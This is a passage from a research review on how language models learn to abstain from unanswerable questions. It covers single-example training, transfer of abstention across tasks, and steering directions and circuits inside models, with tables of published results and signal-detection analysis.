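3. At each token of each reply, the researchers compare the probabilities that the two copies assign to every possible next token.
4. They adjust the first copy to bring its probabilities closer to those of the instructed copy.
5. They repeat this ten times.

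The researchers don't tell the model whether the problem is answerable. They then test it without the instruction. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 744 new problems:

| Training | Correct on answerable problems | Abstains on unanswerable problems | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| None, but with the instruction in the prompt | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| 1,120 problems, answerable and unanswerable | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
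| 672 unanswerable problems | 89.1% | 83.4% | 1.2% |
| One unanswerable problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

The results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter model, which abstained on 85.9% of the unanswerable problems after training on the payphone problem and 79.0% after training on the larger mixed set. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the larger set worked slightly better.

The increase in abstention depended on the missing rate. When Li and Gu restored the sentence that gave the rate and trained on the solvable version, abstention stayed close to its original level. The prompt didn't have to involve arithmetic, since training on one that asked the model to answer a general question without supplying any question raised abstention to 76.2%.

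The improvement also extended to history and graduate-level science. A model may therefore not need abstention examples from every subject, so a shortage of examples in one subject is a less convincing explanation for poor abstention there. But all of these tests used questions with a definite answer or a detectable gap, and none involved creative writing.

The training signal was larger than "one example" suggests, because ten rounds of 32 replies make 320 replies. If these were as long as the model's replies to unanswerable test problems, which averaged 4,524 tokens before training and 2,117 after it, the model made its comparisons at roughly a million tokens. The payphone problem was also unanswerable, so every reply called for abstention, whereas about two-fifths of the problems in the mixed set were solvable. The result is therefore strong evidence against measuring density by the number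 of problems, but not against measuring it by the share of unanswerable problems or the amount of information in each reply.

Training on some single examples improved the model much more than training on others. The researchers ranked 599 unanswerable problems by how much the instruction changed the model's probabilities, then trained separate models on six of them. The two highest-ranked problems raised overall accuracy from 66.9% to an average of 83.2%, and the two lowest produced no real improvement. But the payphone problem, which ranked only 541st, raised accuracy to 86.6%, more than any of the six. Training on a problem helps little when the instruction barely changes the model's probabilities, but above that level the ranking is poor at predicting how much a problem will help.

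The training worked because the model could already recognize most unanswerable problems. Before training, it noted the missing information in its reasoning for nearly four-fifths of them, but then answered 42.7% of those anyway. Training reduced this share to 4.5%. With a small correction for the zero false abstentions, d′ was about 2.9 both before and after training, while the threshold for abstaining fell from about 1.5 to 0.4. Training on the payphone problem therefore seems to have changed how much doubt the model needed before abstaining, and not how well it separated answerable from unanswerable problems.

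A shortage of examples may matter much less when a model can already detect the problem. In He and colleagues' experiment, models rarely asked about contradictory writing requests until they were instructed to. Li and Gu's method might make this questioning permanent, including the needless questions that the instruction caused, but nobody appears to have tried it. The method can't help a model that fails to recognise a gap even when prompted to look for one.

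### Can a model learn to abstain without an answer key?

Yin tested whether a model could learn to withhold causal conclusions when no formal rule supplies the right answer. Each prompt describes a claim with a statistical flaw, such as a confounder, and asks the model to act on the analysis, but doesn't ask whether the claim is sound. Yin trained Qwen2.5-14B on 1,063 prompts with model replies, then rewarded it based on another language model's verdicts. As a control, Yin trained a second copy on the same data with the replies shuffled, so that most were paired with a different prompt.

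| | Withholds when the claim is flawed | Withholds when the claim is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 8.9% |
| After training | 100% | 1.1% |
| After training with shuffled replies | 5% | 91.1% |

Both error rates fell after proper training, so a lower threshold can't explain the improvement. The shuffled copy was trained on the same number of examples, with the same share of abstentions, as the properly trained copy, but it learned to reject sound claims and accept flawed ones. Teaching a model when to abstain depends on attaching abstentions to the right prompts.

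The rewards may have contributed nothing, because the model already abstained in all the rated cases after training on the written replies, before the reward stage began. The results therefore show that good examples can replace a formal answer key, but not that a judge model's rewards can.

The 100% score is also limited evidence that the results generalise. The 40 rated replies for each version came from only eight prompt templates. The training prompts belonged to the same families of tasks as the test prompts, and Yin did not document a check for overlap between individual prompts in the two sets. The model might have learned to recognise familiar flaws without learning to judge evidence more generally.

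The lack of an answer key also caused problems in grading. An automatic judge marked 56.2% of the shuffled copy's replies to flawed claims as correct, but language models in two later rating sessions put the figure at 5%. The false abstention rates in the table come from the automatic judge. The later raters rechecked only 18 of the properly trained model's 281 replies to sound claims and found at most one false abstention.

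Yin also compared these tasks with others that had a formal answer. Training raised the score by 0.28 on the tasks with formal answers and by 0.75 on the causal claims, the opposite of what we would expect if checkable answers made abstention easier to learn. The gap may be partly due to the two kinds of task having different amounts of room for improvement. Its size is also uncertain, because the ratings from the two sessions differed on a third of the replies to the tasks with formal answers.

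### Does density cause the differences between task families?

For density to explain a gap between two task families, they must differ in density, and that difference must be large enough to produce the gap. As a rough formula:

gap due to density = difference in density × effect of density on abstention

The experiments estimate the second factor, and only within particular tasks. In the study by Oh and colleagues, raising the share of unanswerable questions from zero to about half increased abstention by 62 percentage points. If half of a model's factual training examples called for abstention and none of its creative ones did, that difference in density could produce a very large gap in abstention between the two tasks. If the shares were 2% and 1%, the effect would probably be much smaller. Nobody has published the real shares, and the effect may differ between poems and profiles.

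Existing results also don't clearly follow the predicted order. If factual questions provide the most signal about when to abstain, GPT-6 Astra should have done better on AA-Omniscience than on CausalDS, but it did worse. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the two tests require abstention for different reasons and OpenAI may have given Astra far more training on causal problems than outsiders would guess. But the explanation can fit either result by assuming a different training mix, so it isn't very informative until someone measures the mix.

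Checkable answers may even make models worse at abstaining. They make it easy to reward a model for answering correctly, but if every training problem has an answer, the model is never rewarded for abstaining. A task family can therefore provide plenty of signal about how to answer and very little about when to abstain. This could be why reasoning training reduced abstention in AbstentionBench, even on mathematics and science.

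Training signal affects abstention within a task, but no study has shown that it causes the differences between factual, causal and creative tasks. Sparse training signal could explain why models seem weak at abstaining in creative writing, but so could ambiguous requests, prompts that don't mention abstaining, and the difficulty of knowing which details a user wants to be true. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the amount of signal for each type of task while keeping the prompts and the total amount of training constant.

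## Does abstention learned on one task carry over to another?

Models that abstain well on one task may abstain well on another only because they are stronger overall, or because their developers trained them on both. Researchers can rule out these explanations by training a model to abstain on one task and testing it on a second task before and after the training. If the model gets better at separating the items it should answer from those it shouldn't on the second task, the two tasks must share something that the training changed.

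More abstention on the second task doesn't show that the ability to abstain carried over, because the training may only have lowered the model's threshold for abstaining. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained copies of a small model that differed only in the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions. The copy with no penalty abstained on 82.4% of unanswerable questions and 36.2% of answerable ones. The copy with a 1-point penalty abstained on 68.1% and 20.4%. Both results give a d′ of about 1.3, so the two copies distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones about equally well. The copy with no penalty would have looked clearly better if the paper had reported only recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

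A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because the two tasks may require different abilities, or the model may have learned some quirk of the training questions instead of when to abstain.

### The disagreement over R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (2023) sorted training questions by whether the model could already answer them correctly, and trained it to decline the ones it couldn't. The paper called this learned ability to decline a "meta-skill" that does not depend on the task and improves when training covers several tasks.

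Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, were more sceptical. Most of the 11 methods they tested needed a separate set of questions for training or tuning, and they warned that relying on one could harm performance in other areas of knowledge. According to Wen and colleagues, an appendix to Feng and colleagues' paper reports that models trained to abstain struggled to do so in new domains. Feng and colleagues instead proposed having several language models check each other's answers, which doesn't require a separate set of questions.

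Luo and colleagues still cited the finding in September 2026 as a known limit of training models to abstain. But both sides could be right, because training on several tasks may teach something more general than training on one.

### From maths to other subjects

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in two stages. It first imitated about 4,600 written replies from eight domains, including medicine and ethics. It then practised on maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable, with these rewards:

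| Problem | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation of what is missing | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any other reply | 0 |

The model also earned a point for using the required format. These are its abstention rates before and after both stages:

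| Test questions | In the training data? | Unanswerable: before → after | Answerable: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Yes, in both stages | 6.4% → 68.6% | 4.5% → 0.4% |
| Biology | Yes, first stage | 20.0% → 82.0% | 34.0% → 25.0% |
| Social bias | Yes, first stage | 10.0% → 98.0% | 34.0% → 21.0% |
| Reading comprehension | Yes, first stage | 2.5% → 76.0% | 23.5% → 29.0% |
| Medicine | Yes, first stage | 0.0% → 53.0% | 5.0% → 11.0% |
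| World knowledge | Yes, first stage | 20.5% → 58.5% | 21.5% → 39.0% |
| Fact-checking | Yes, first stage | 12.0% → 73.0% | 47.0% → 50.0% |
| Ethics | Yes, first stage | 8.0% → 31.0% | 0.0% → 8.0% |
| Facts about people and things (PopQA) | No | 35.8% → 60.6% | 8.6% → 12.0% |
| School and university subjects (MMLU) | No | 15.0% → 14.6% | 4.6% → 2.6% |
| Carnatic music (CQA) | No | 39.7% → 45.5% | 35.4% → 38.9% |

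The last three rows come from Abstain-QA and are the better test of transfer, because the training data did not include those question sets. Discrimination improved on PopQA, where d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.4. On MMLU, recall fell slightly (the paper's text says it rose), but false abstention also fell, and d′ rose from about 0.6 to 0.9. On Carnatic music, d′ stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. The model mostly just abstained more on the music questions, though Liang and colleagues present this result as a sign that abstention transfers beyond the trained domains.

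In a further test on SelfAware, the model's recall rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. The paper does not report false abstention there, so the gain could come from a lower threshold for abstaining.

Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence of transfer. They trained a copy of the model only on the maths problems, without the first stage. This copy abstained on 65.1% of the unanswerable questions across all eight domains and on 12.5% of the answerable ones. The paper doesn't split these figures by domain, but the other published results imply that the test had about 480 unanswerable maths questions and 1,000 from the other domains, with the same numbers of answerable ones.

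The copy therefore abstained on about 963 unanswerable questions. Even if these included all 480 in maths, at least 483 came from the other domains, a recall of at least 48%, up from 11% before training. The copy also made about 185 false abstentions, so its false abstention rate outside maths was at most 19%, down from 26%. A lower threshold can't produce more correct abstentions and fewer false ones, so the maths training must have helped in other domains.

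Part of this gain may come from the model getting better at expressing abstention rather than at detecting a gap. Before training, it abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones in six of the eight domains, which is worse than chance. When Liang and colleagues put five worked maths problems in the prompt, the model's overall recall rose from 9.4% to 59.2% without any training, while false abstention rose only from 18.8% to 23.2%. The examples may have shown the model what kind of reply the test required.

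### Can the ranking carry over without the threshold?

A model could learn which items deserve more doubt but apply the wrong cut-off on a new task. Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Only Pass Once* by attaching a small network to Qwen2.5 that adjusts the model's internal activity without changing its weights. They are a different team from the Luo and colleagues who rewrote training examples.

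They trained it on αNLI, which gives two observations and asks which of two explanations is more plausible. To make an item unanswerable, they replaced both observations with unrelated text. They then tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, and made items unanswerable in the same way. The two tasks are fairly similar, since both are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

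The 7-billion-parameter model's abstention score carried over well to HellaSwag, where it separated answerable from unanswerable items with an AUROC of 0.934. That model abstained on 84.8% of the unanswerable items, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model abstained on only 8%.

The larger model's overall score, which counts correct answers and correct abstentions, was still 72.6% on HellaSwag, compared with 88.0% on αNLI. Resetting the threshold seems to have added only about 1 percentage point, so most of the remaining loss probably came from wrong answers.

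The threshold mattered more when the researchers trained the network on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The network then wrongly abstained on 27% of the answerable HellaSwag items. Resetting the threshold raised the overall score from 68.2% to 74.4%. Training on a mixture of αNLI and MuSiQue cut false abstention to 10% and gave the same overall score without a reset. This fits the claim in *R-Tuning* that training on several tasks helps.

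However, the training gave no overall advantage on HellaSwag. The ordinary model scored 78.4% when the researchers added a "cannot answer" option to its prompt and set the threshold in the same way. The unanswerable items were also artificial, so a network could do well on both tests by learning to notice unrelated text, without learning to judge whether evidence is sufficient.

The same paper includes a test with human labels, using SQuAD 2.0, another reading dataset called RepLiQA, and two versions of MuSiQue. The task was to decide whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question. These are the average shares of correct decisions for the 7-billion-parameter model:

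| Method | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| Comparing internal activity with a fixed pattern | 82.5% | 80.2% |

On a new dataset, the model got 71.3% right when simply asked, which was better than after either kind of training. The fixed pattern, which is the difference between the model's average activity on answerable and unanswerable examples, lost little accuracy. Lim and colleagues also found that such a pattern transferred to a new set of trivia questions.

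This comparison favours the fixed pattern, because the researchers reset its threshold for each new dataset but left the trained methods unchanged. They set the threshold so that half the items counted as unanswerable, which matched the true share. Some of the trained methods' loss of 16 to 22 points could therefore come from badly placed thresholds rather than a weaker ability to tell answerable items from unanswerable ones.

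### Can a model learn to predict its own failures?

A model may also need to abstain because a problem is beyond its ability. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. To find out which problems a model could solve, they had it try each one five times. They then rewarded it for predicting the result.

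The scores below average the F1 for decisions to solve and the F1 for decisions to delegate:

| Trained on | Tested on | Qwen3-1.7B: before → after | Qwen3-4B: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Maths | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.51 → 0.80 |
| Science | Maths | 0.53 → 0.79 | 0.51 → 0.78 |
| Science | Science | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.42 → 0.64 |
| Maths | Science | 0.46 → 0.63 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| Maths | Coding | 0.36 → 0.64 | 0.41 → 0.57 |
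| Science | Coding | 0.36 → 0.58 | 0.41 → 0.63 |

Training on science prepared the models for maths almost as well as training on maths did. The reverse worked less well, especially for the 4-billion-parameter model. Coding differs more from the training tasks, because the models had to judge whether they could write a working program.

A lower threshold for delegating explains only part of the gain on coding. Before training, both models attempted every coding problem, so their F1 for delegating was zero, and even delegating at random would have raised their scores. After maths training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model delegated 17% of the coding problems and scored 0.64. Delegating that many at random would have given a score of about 0.46. The published figures imply that the model delegated roughly 35% of the problems it couldn't solve and 4% of those it could, so it chose well but still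 attempted most of the problems it should have delegated.

At least part of what transferred was knowledge of each model's own abilities, rather than of which problems are hard for any language model. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared the models' decisions about which coding problems to delegate with the success rates of an unrelated model. The decisions tracked each model's own success more closely than the unrelated model's. They also scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher than a rule that delegated the same number of problems but chose the ones the unrelated model did worst on.

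### From invented terms to real facts

In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) trained models on questions that pair a real term with an invented one. A good reply explains the real term and says that the invented one doesn't seem to exist. No model can know anything about an invented term, so the researchers hoped to teach models to recognise missing knowledge in general, instead of teaching them which facts they lack.

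Researchers ran 400 pairs of training runs on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Both runs in a pair used the same amount of training data, but one replaced about 13% of the ordinary examples with questions about invented terms.

The test closest to the training task used new invented terms from technology and social media, two topics held out of training. The median gain was about 25 percentage points for the Gemma models but only 0.2 to 1.2 points for the Llama models. Gemma's replies on this test also became more than 40% longer. A reply has to mention both terms to pass, so some of Gemma's gain may have come from writing more.

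FactScore, which checks the individual claims in longer factual texts, is further from the training task, and scores on it rose by only 0.4 to 0.9 points. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about 0.3 points. Neither test measures abstention directly. The models learned to flag invented terms, and they explicitly claimed not to know real terms only slightly more often, by at most 1.8 points. But there is little sign that the training made them more careful about other facts.

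*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trains models on a more ordinary kind of factual question, where the answer depends on time, and they have to reply "No Answer" when a question is unanswerable. Transfer from these to other factual questions would be between fairly similar tasks, because an evaluator can check the answers to both against a text or a known fact.

### Does judging other solutions help?

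Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, trained models to say which of two solutions to a maths problem was more trustworthy, but didn't train them to abstain. They then gave the models further maths training and tested them on AbstentionBench, whose varied questions differ greatly from the training task in both subject and form.

With an ordinary prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model's recall was 51.8%, compared with 45.2% for a model that had only the standard maths training. But practice on more maths solutions, without any comparisons, also helped. These are approximate values of d′, calculated from the published recall, precision and abstention rates:

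| Model size | Standard maths training | More maths solutions | Comparing solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.62 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| 8 billion | 1.56 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| 14 billion | 1.75 | 1.78 | 1.84 |

Comparing solutions gave the best discrimination at every size, but it beat the same amount of ordinary practice by only 0.03 to 0.06. If judging solutions teaches a general skill, that skill has a small effect on abstention.

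Li and colleagues also tested the 4-billion-parameter model on questions with several retrieved documents. When the documents disagreed and left no clear answer, the model trained by comparing solutions correctly abstained 35.1% of the time, compared with 31.6% after standard maths training. When the documents agreed, it got 80.4% right, compared with 76.7%. But the model abstained on 42.1% of the conflicting cases before any of this training, so comparing solutions only partly offset the loss caused by maths training.

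The researchers also trained a model directly on abstaining from unanswerable maths problems. It had a higher F1 on AbstentionBench than the model that had compared solutions, but it abstained from many questions it should have answered. At 14 billion parameters with an ordinary prompt, it got 76.7% of the answerable questions right, compared with 85.2% for the other model. Its unanswerable problems came from the same collection that Liang and colleagues used, but the final stage of its training rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, with no specific penalty for false abstention. Liang and colleagues included such a penalty, and their model falsely abstained less often than a copy trained without it. Training on maths problems from the same collection can therefore teach a model to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones or just to abstain more, depending on the rest of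 the training.

### Which kinds of transfer have researchers tested?

The rows below are the tasks that models trained on, and the columns are the tasks that tested them:

| | Factual questions | Maths, science, coding or common sense | Causal identifiability | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Factual questions** | Mixed: large gains for some models, but trained judgments often fail on new datasets | Ranking carries over to common sense, but the threshold may not | Not tested | Not tested |
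| **Maths, science, coding or common sense** | Some gain in discrimination, often with a change in threshold | Good between maths and science, and moderate for coding | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Causal claims** | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Creative writing** | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

αNLI is the closest task in these studies to causal reasoning, because explaining an observation often means naming a cause. But a model can pick the more plausible of two explanations without knowing whether a causal effect can be identified from the data. Yin trained a model to withhold flawed causal claims, but tested it on the same kinds of claims.

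There is even less evidence for creative writing. Liang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their model's abstention would transfer to more open-ended tasks. A model that has learned to look for missing quantities in maths problems might ask for the name of the grandfather's ship before writing the birthday poem. But it might also ask for a ship's name before writing about an imaginary sailor, where it could invent one. In that case, only its threshold for abstaining would have transferred.

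## Is there one abstention mechanism inside the model?

Researchers can examine the numbers an open model computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. If unanswerable reading questions, flawed maths problems and false premises all changed those numbers in the same way, that would be evidence for a single general capacity for abstention.

### What is a direction, and what can it show?

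Each layer of a language model represents a prompt as lists of thousands of numbers, its activations. We can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a way of moving the point, by raising some of the numbers and lowering others. To find a direction for abstention, researchers usually run a model on two sets of questions and subtract one average from the other:

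direction = average activations on unanswerable questions − average activations on answerable questions

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (2, 1) on answerable questions and (5, 5) on unanswerable ones. The direction would be the difference, (3, 4). Steering adds this direction to an answerable question's activations, making them more like those of an unanswerable one.

Researchers can also use the direction to measure activations without changing them. Scaled to a length of 1, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), so a new question with activations of (4, 3) scores 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. The answerable questions average 2 and the unanswerable ones average 7, so the new question is slightly closer to the unanswerable ones.

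If steering causes more abstention than an equally large push in a random direction, activity along the steering direction can influence whether the model abstains. That doesn't prove the direction represents missing knowledge or evidence, because the two sets of questions may also differ in topic or style, and the subtraction picks up those differences. Steering also applies the same push to every question, so more abstention doesn't show that the model has become better at choosing which questions to decline.

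*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) applied both methods to two open models, using directions from four sets of questions about passages. Strong steering toward abstention made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.2, so the steered models barely distinguished the two kinds of question.

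Reading the directions was more informative. A direction from one set of questions identified unanswerable questions in the other sets almost as well as those sets' own directions, if the researchers reset the threshold each time. This is consistent with a shared ability to recognise unanswerable questions and thresholds that vary by task. But all four sets test reading, and the directions worked less well on CREPE, the Reddit questions with false assumptions, where F1 was only 59–62%.

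### Do different kinds of unanswerable question share a direction?

Lim and colleagues compared three less similar tasks: questions whose answer is missing from a passage, unsolvable maths problems, and questions with false premises. They extracted a direction for each task in three open models and measured the overlap with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarities ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, so the directions overlapped but were far from identical.

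The researchers then calculated the single direction that best fitted all three. It accounted for 55–67% of their combined squared length, but it would have accounted for 33% even if the three directions were perpendicular. The shared direction was almost identical to a simple average of the three.

To test its effect, the researchers took 100 answerable questions of each kind that the model normally answered, and steered the model toward abstention. They also tried TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that they had not used to find the direction. These are the resulting abstention rates:

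| Model | Reading | Maths | False-premise test | TriviaQA | Highest rate with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 94% | 88% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 78% | 95% | 92% | 91% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 92% | 96% | 93% | 12% |

Pushing the model's activations along the shared direction clearly has an effect that pushing them in a random direction does not, although the researchers tried only one random direction per model. The push was also large. For Llama and Qwen, it was 65% as long as the model's typical activations at that layer, so steering may have produced states that rarely occur in normal use.

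Some replies that counted as abstentions were false. When asked a TriviaQA question about who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Llama model replied that there was no record of any such person, but the answer is Cleopatra. The judge counted a reply as an abstention if it claimed that the question was unanswerable or rested on a false premise, even if that claim was wrong or the reply also gave an answer.

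This matters most for Qwen. On the three tasks used to find the direction, Qwen withheld an answer completely in 28% of cases, compared with 97% for Llama and 83% for Gemma. In another 60%, it objected to the question but still gave an answer, such as "no one". Nearly all of these replies wrongly rejected the question's premise, so the shared direction mostly triggered false objections in Qwen.

Steering in the opposite direction made the models answer most of the questions on which they had correctly abstained, reducing abstention from 100% to between 10% and 22%. But steering in a random direction also reduced it, to between 58% and 80%, so some of the effect came from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

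Each task's own direction also had a distinct effect. On one answerable question about a computer network, steering Llama with the reading direction made it respond that the passage lacked the information. The maths direction made it call the question too vague, and the false-premise direction made it respond that the question might be a trick. The models seem to have a shared tendency to withhold answers across tasks, but the reason they give varies with the task.

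That tendency may not be specific to missing knowledge or evidence. Steering with the shared direction also made the models withhold replies to 64–90% of conversational openers, such as greetings, up from 8–14% without steering. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may capture a general reluctance to respond.

### How similar are ambiguity and missing knowledge?

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* uses pairs of nearly identical questions to reduce the risk that a direction reflects topic or style. In one pair for ambiguity, the first question is when the film *Casino Royale* came out, and the second specifies the 2006 film. In one pair for missing knowledge, the first question is who wrote an invented novel, and the second is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The researchers calculated each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 new ones.

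In Qwen3-4B, steering along either direction changed abstention on both kinds of question. In one example, the model had given a confident wrong answer, but steering along the ambiguity direction led it to ask which bill the question referred to. Directions from matched pairs had larger effects than directions from unrelated sets of questions.

But the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.163. Two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so some overlap is likely. Still, each direction accounts for less than 3% (0.163²) of the other's squared length.

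The two kinds of question also differed in how clearly the model's activations separated them from their answerable partners. In the middle layers, the gap between the average activations grew relative to the spread for missing-knowledge questions, but not for ambiguous ones. One possible explanation is that an invented name stands out, whereas a model can detect the ambiguity in *Casino Royale* only if it has learned that there is more than one film. The missing-knowledge direction might therefore partly represent unfamiliar names.

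The main results come from one small model, with some tests on Llama-3.2-3B. These results show that steering can affect two kinds of abstention even when their directions have little in common.

### Which parts of the model decide?

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, searched for the parts of a model that produce abstention, which a direction doesn't identify. They used unanswerable questions from three benchmarks to study ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each layer of these models has attention heads, which carry information between words, and a block that processes each word separately. Each head and block adds its output to a running total, which determines the first word of the reply.

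The researchers summarised the decision as a margin:

margin = highest score for a word that starts an answer − highest score for a word that starts an abstention

A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time. Because the total is a sum, the researchers could also estimate how much each component added to or subtracted from the margin.

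They located the circuit in three steps:

1. They gave each component a dial that could turn its output down, and adjusted all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. They repeated the adjustment with pressure to turn every dial up. Components whose dials stayed down formed the "abstention-promoting" group.
3. They repeated it with pressure to turn every dial down. Components whose dials stayed up formed the "commitment-promoting" group.

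The two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components. The commitment group tended to be in earlier layers. Even when a model correctly abstained, the combined effect of its components favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, then shifted toward abstention. The preference for "Unknown" that Ling and colleagues observed in Olmo-3-7B also appeared late.

The researchers then amplified each group by up to three times. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the published error rates:

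| | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it should not | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.4% | 32.0% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Commitment group amplified | 58.2% | 21.0% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Abstention group amplified | 80.3% | 41.5% | 1.1 | −0.3 |

Amplifying either group moved the threshold but barely changed discrimination. Kumaran and colleagues saw a similar effect when they steered confidence, which changed how often a model declined much more than how well it chose what to decline.

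Removing the commitment group damaged discrimination. It lowered the AUROC of the margin by 0.17 on average, whereas removing the same number of random components lowered it by 0.07. Removing the commitment group also made the models abstain less, which is odd because the group is thought to promote answering, so removing it should make them abstain more.

The name "commitment group" may be misleading. Each dial's setting depends on whether a component adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Suppose a component adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts 2 points on unanswerable ones. Its dial would stay up, which would place it in the commitment group, even though it helps the model abstain when it should. If the group contains many such components, removing it would make a model worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones and less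 likely to abstain.

The circuit contained information that the models didn't fully use in their own decisions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components, and 81.4% of its decisions to answer or abstain were correct, compared with 69.2% using the margin alone and about 69% for a classifier trained on the same number of random components. The circuit classifier was also more accurate than the margin on two new sets of questions, in all ten models and in two larger ones.

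This suggests that some signals of answerability are useful for several kinds of factual question. But the paper presents only one circuit for each model. To find out whether a model uses the same components for reading questions and for questions with no known answer, researchers would have to locate a circuit for each kind of question and compare them.

### Do models detect the problem and answer anyway?

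Gu and colleagues call one common failure the detection-to-abstention gap: a reasoning model notes that information is missing but then answers. To close it, they trained two models to write a verdict on whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. The test questions covered maths, history, science and medicine:

| | Notes missing information | Abstains when information is missing | Abstains when nothing is missing |
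|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), before | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), after | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, before | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, after | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% |

Before this training, the models abstained in about 40% of the cases where they had noted the problem, and afterwards in more than 99%. The training rewarded replies that matched the model's own written verdict, which helps explain the high figure. Qwen3 still failed to note the missing information in 27% of cases, so almost all of its remaining errors were failures to detect it.

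Simpler training, which rewarded only correct answers and abstentions, left Qwen3 with a gap of about 14 percentage points, according to the paper's text. The main table gives a lower detection rate, which would make the gap about 6 points.

Vision-language models, which accept images or video as well as text, show a similar gap. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 of them on 1,404 matched pairs of physics tasks. In some pairs, a wall hides the outcome in one of the videos. In others, one video shows a chaotic event, such as tumbling dice, but stops before the outcome is clear. Other pairs use the same video for both tasks, but one task asks a question that can't be answered from the video.

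When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, the models abstained on only 3–49% of the unanswerable tasks. When it told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 30% to 83%, while its false abstention rate rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. Gemini was therefore much better at recognising missing evidence than its original 30% rate suggested.

The researchers looked for that ability inside three open models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, classifiers trained on the model's internal activity during one kind of task distinguished answerable from unanswerable tasks of another kind with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.91. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test results to choose the best layer for each comparison. The signal was about as strong on tasks where the model had confidently given an unsupported answer.

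The effect of steering depended on the kind of missing evidence. Directions from the tasks with hidden outcomes raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention on other kinds of answerable task from 11% to 75%, whereas directions from the chaotic tasks raised it only to 15%. The direction from the chaotic videos raised abstention to 70% on other chaotic videos, and it was almost perpendicular to the other directions. This model therefore seems to represent hidden and unpredictable outcomes differently, although both call for the same reply. The contrast was also clear in Gemma 4 E4B but weak in LLaVA-Video-7B.

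### Does a shared direction mean a shared ability?

Steering could trigger a step that many kinds of abstention share, even if the model detects each kind of problem separately. Similarly, a building can have separate smoke and gas detectors that set off the same siren, and setting off the siren with its test button doesn't show that one detector can sense both dangers.

Several results are consistent with this. The shared direction that Lim and colleagues found also suppressed replies to greetings, which contain nothing unanswerable to detect. The directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge had little in common, but each affected both kinds of question. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) likewise found distinct directions for incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests, but steering along any of them had much the same effect.

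Transfer between reading tests is stronger evidence of shared detection than high abstention rates under steering, because in a reading test the direction has to separate new questions correctly. The evidence is still incomplete, because researchers usually read the activations at the end of the prompt, when separate detectors may already have fed into a common preparation to abstain. A direction could then separate both kinds of question by picking up that preparation.

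Disabling one detector would be a more revealing test. If researchers could remove a model's ability to recognise missing passages without affecting its ability to recognise false premises, the two abilities would depend on at least partly separate detection. If every such attempt damaged both equally, a common detector would be more plausible. Researchers would need to compare d′, not just abstention rates.

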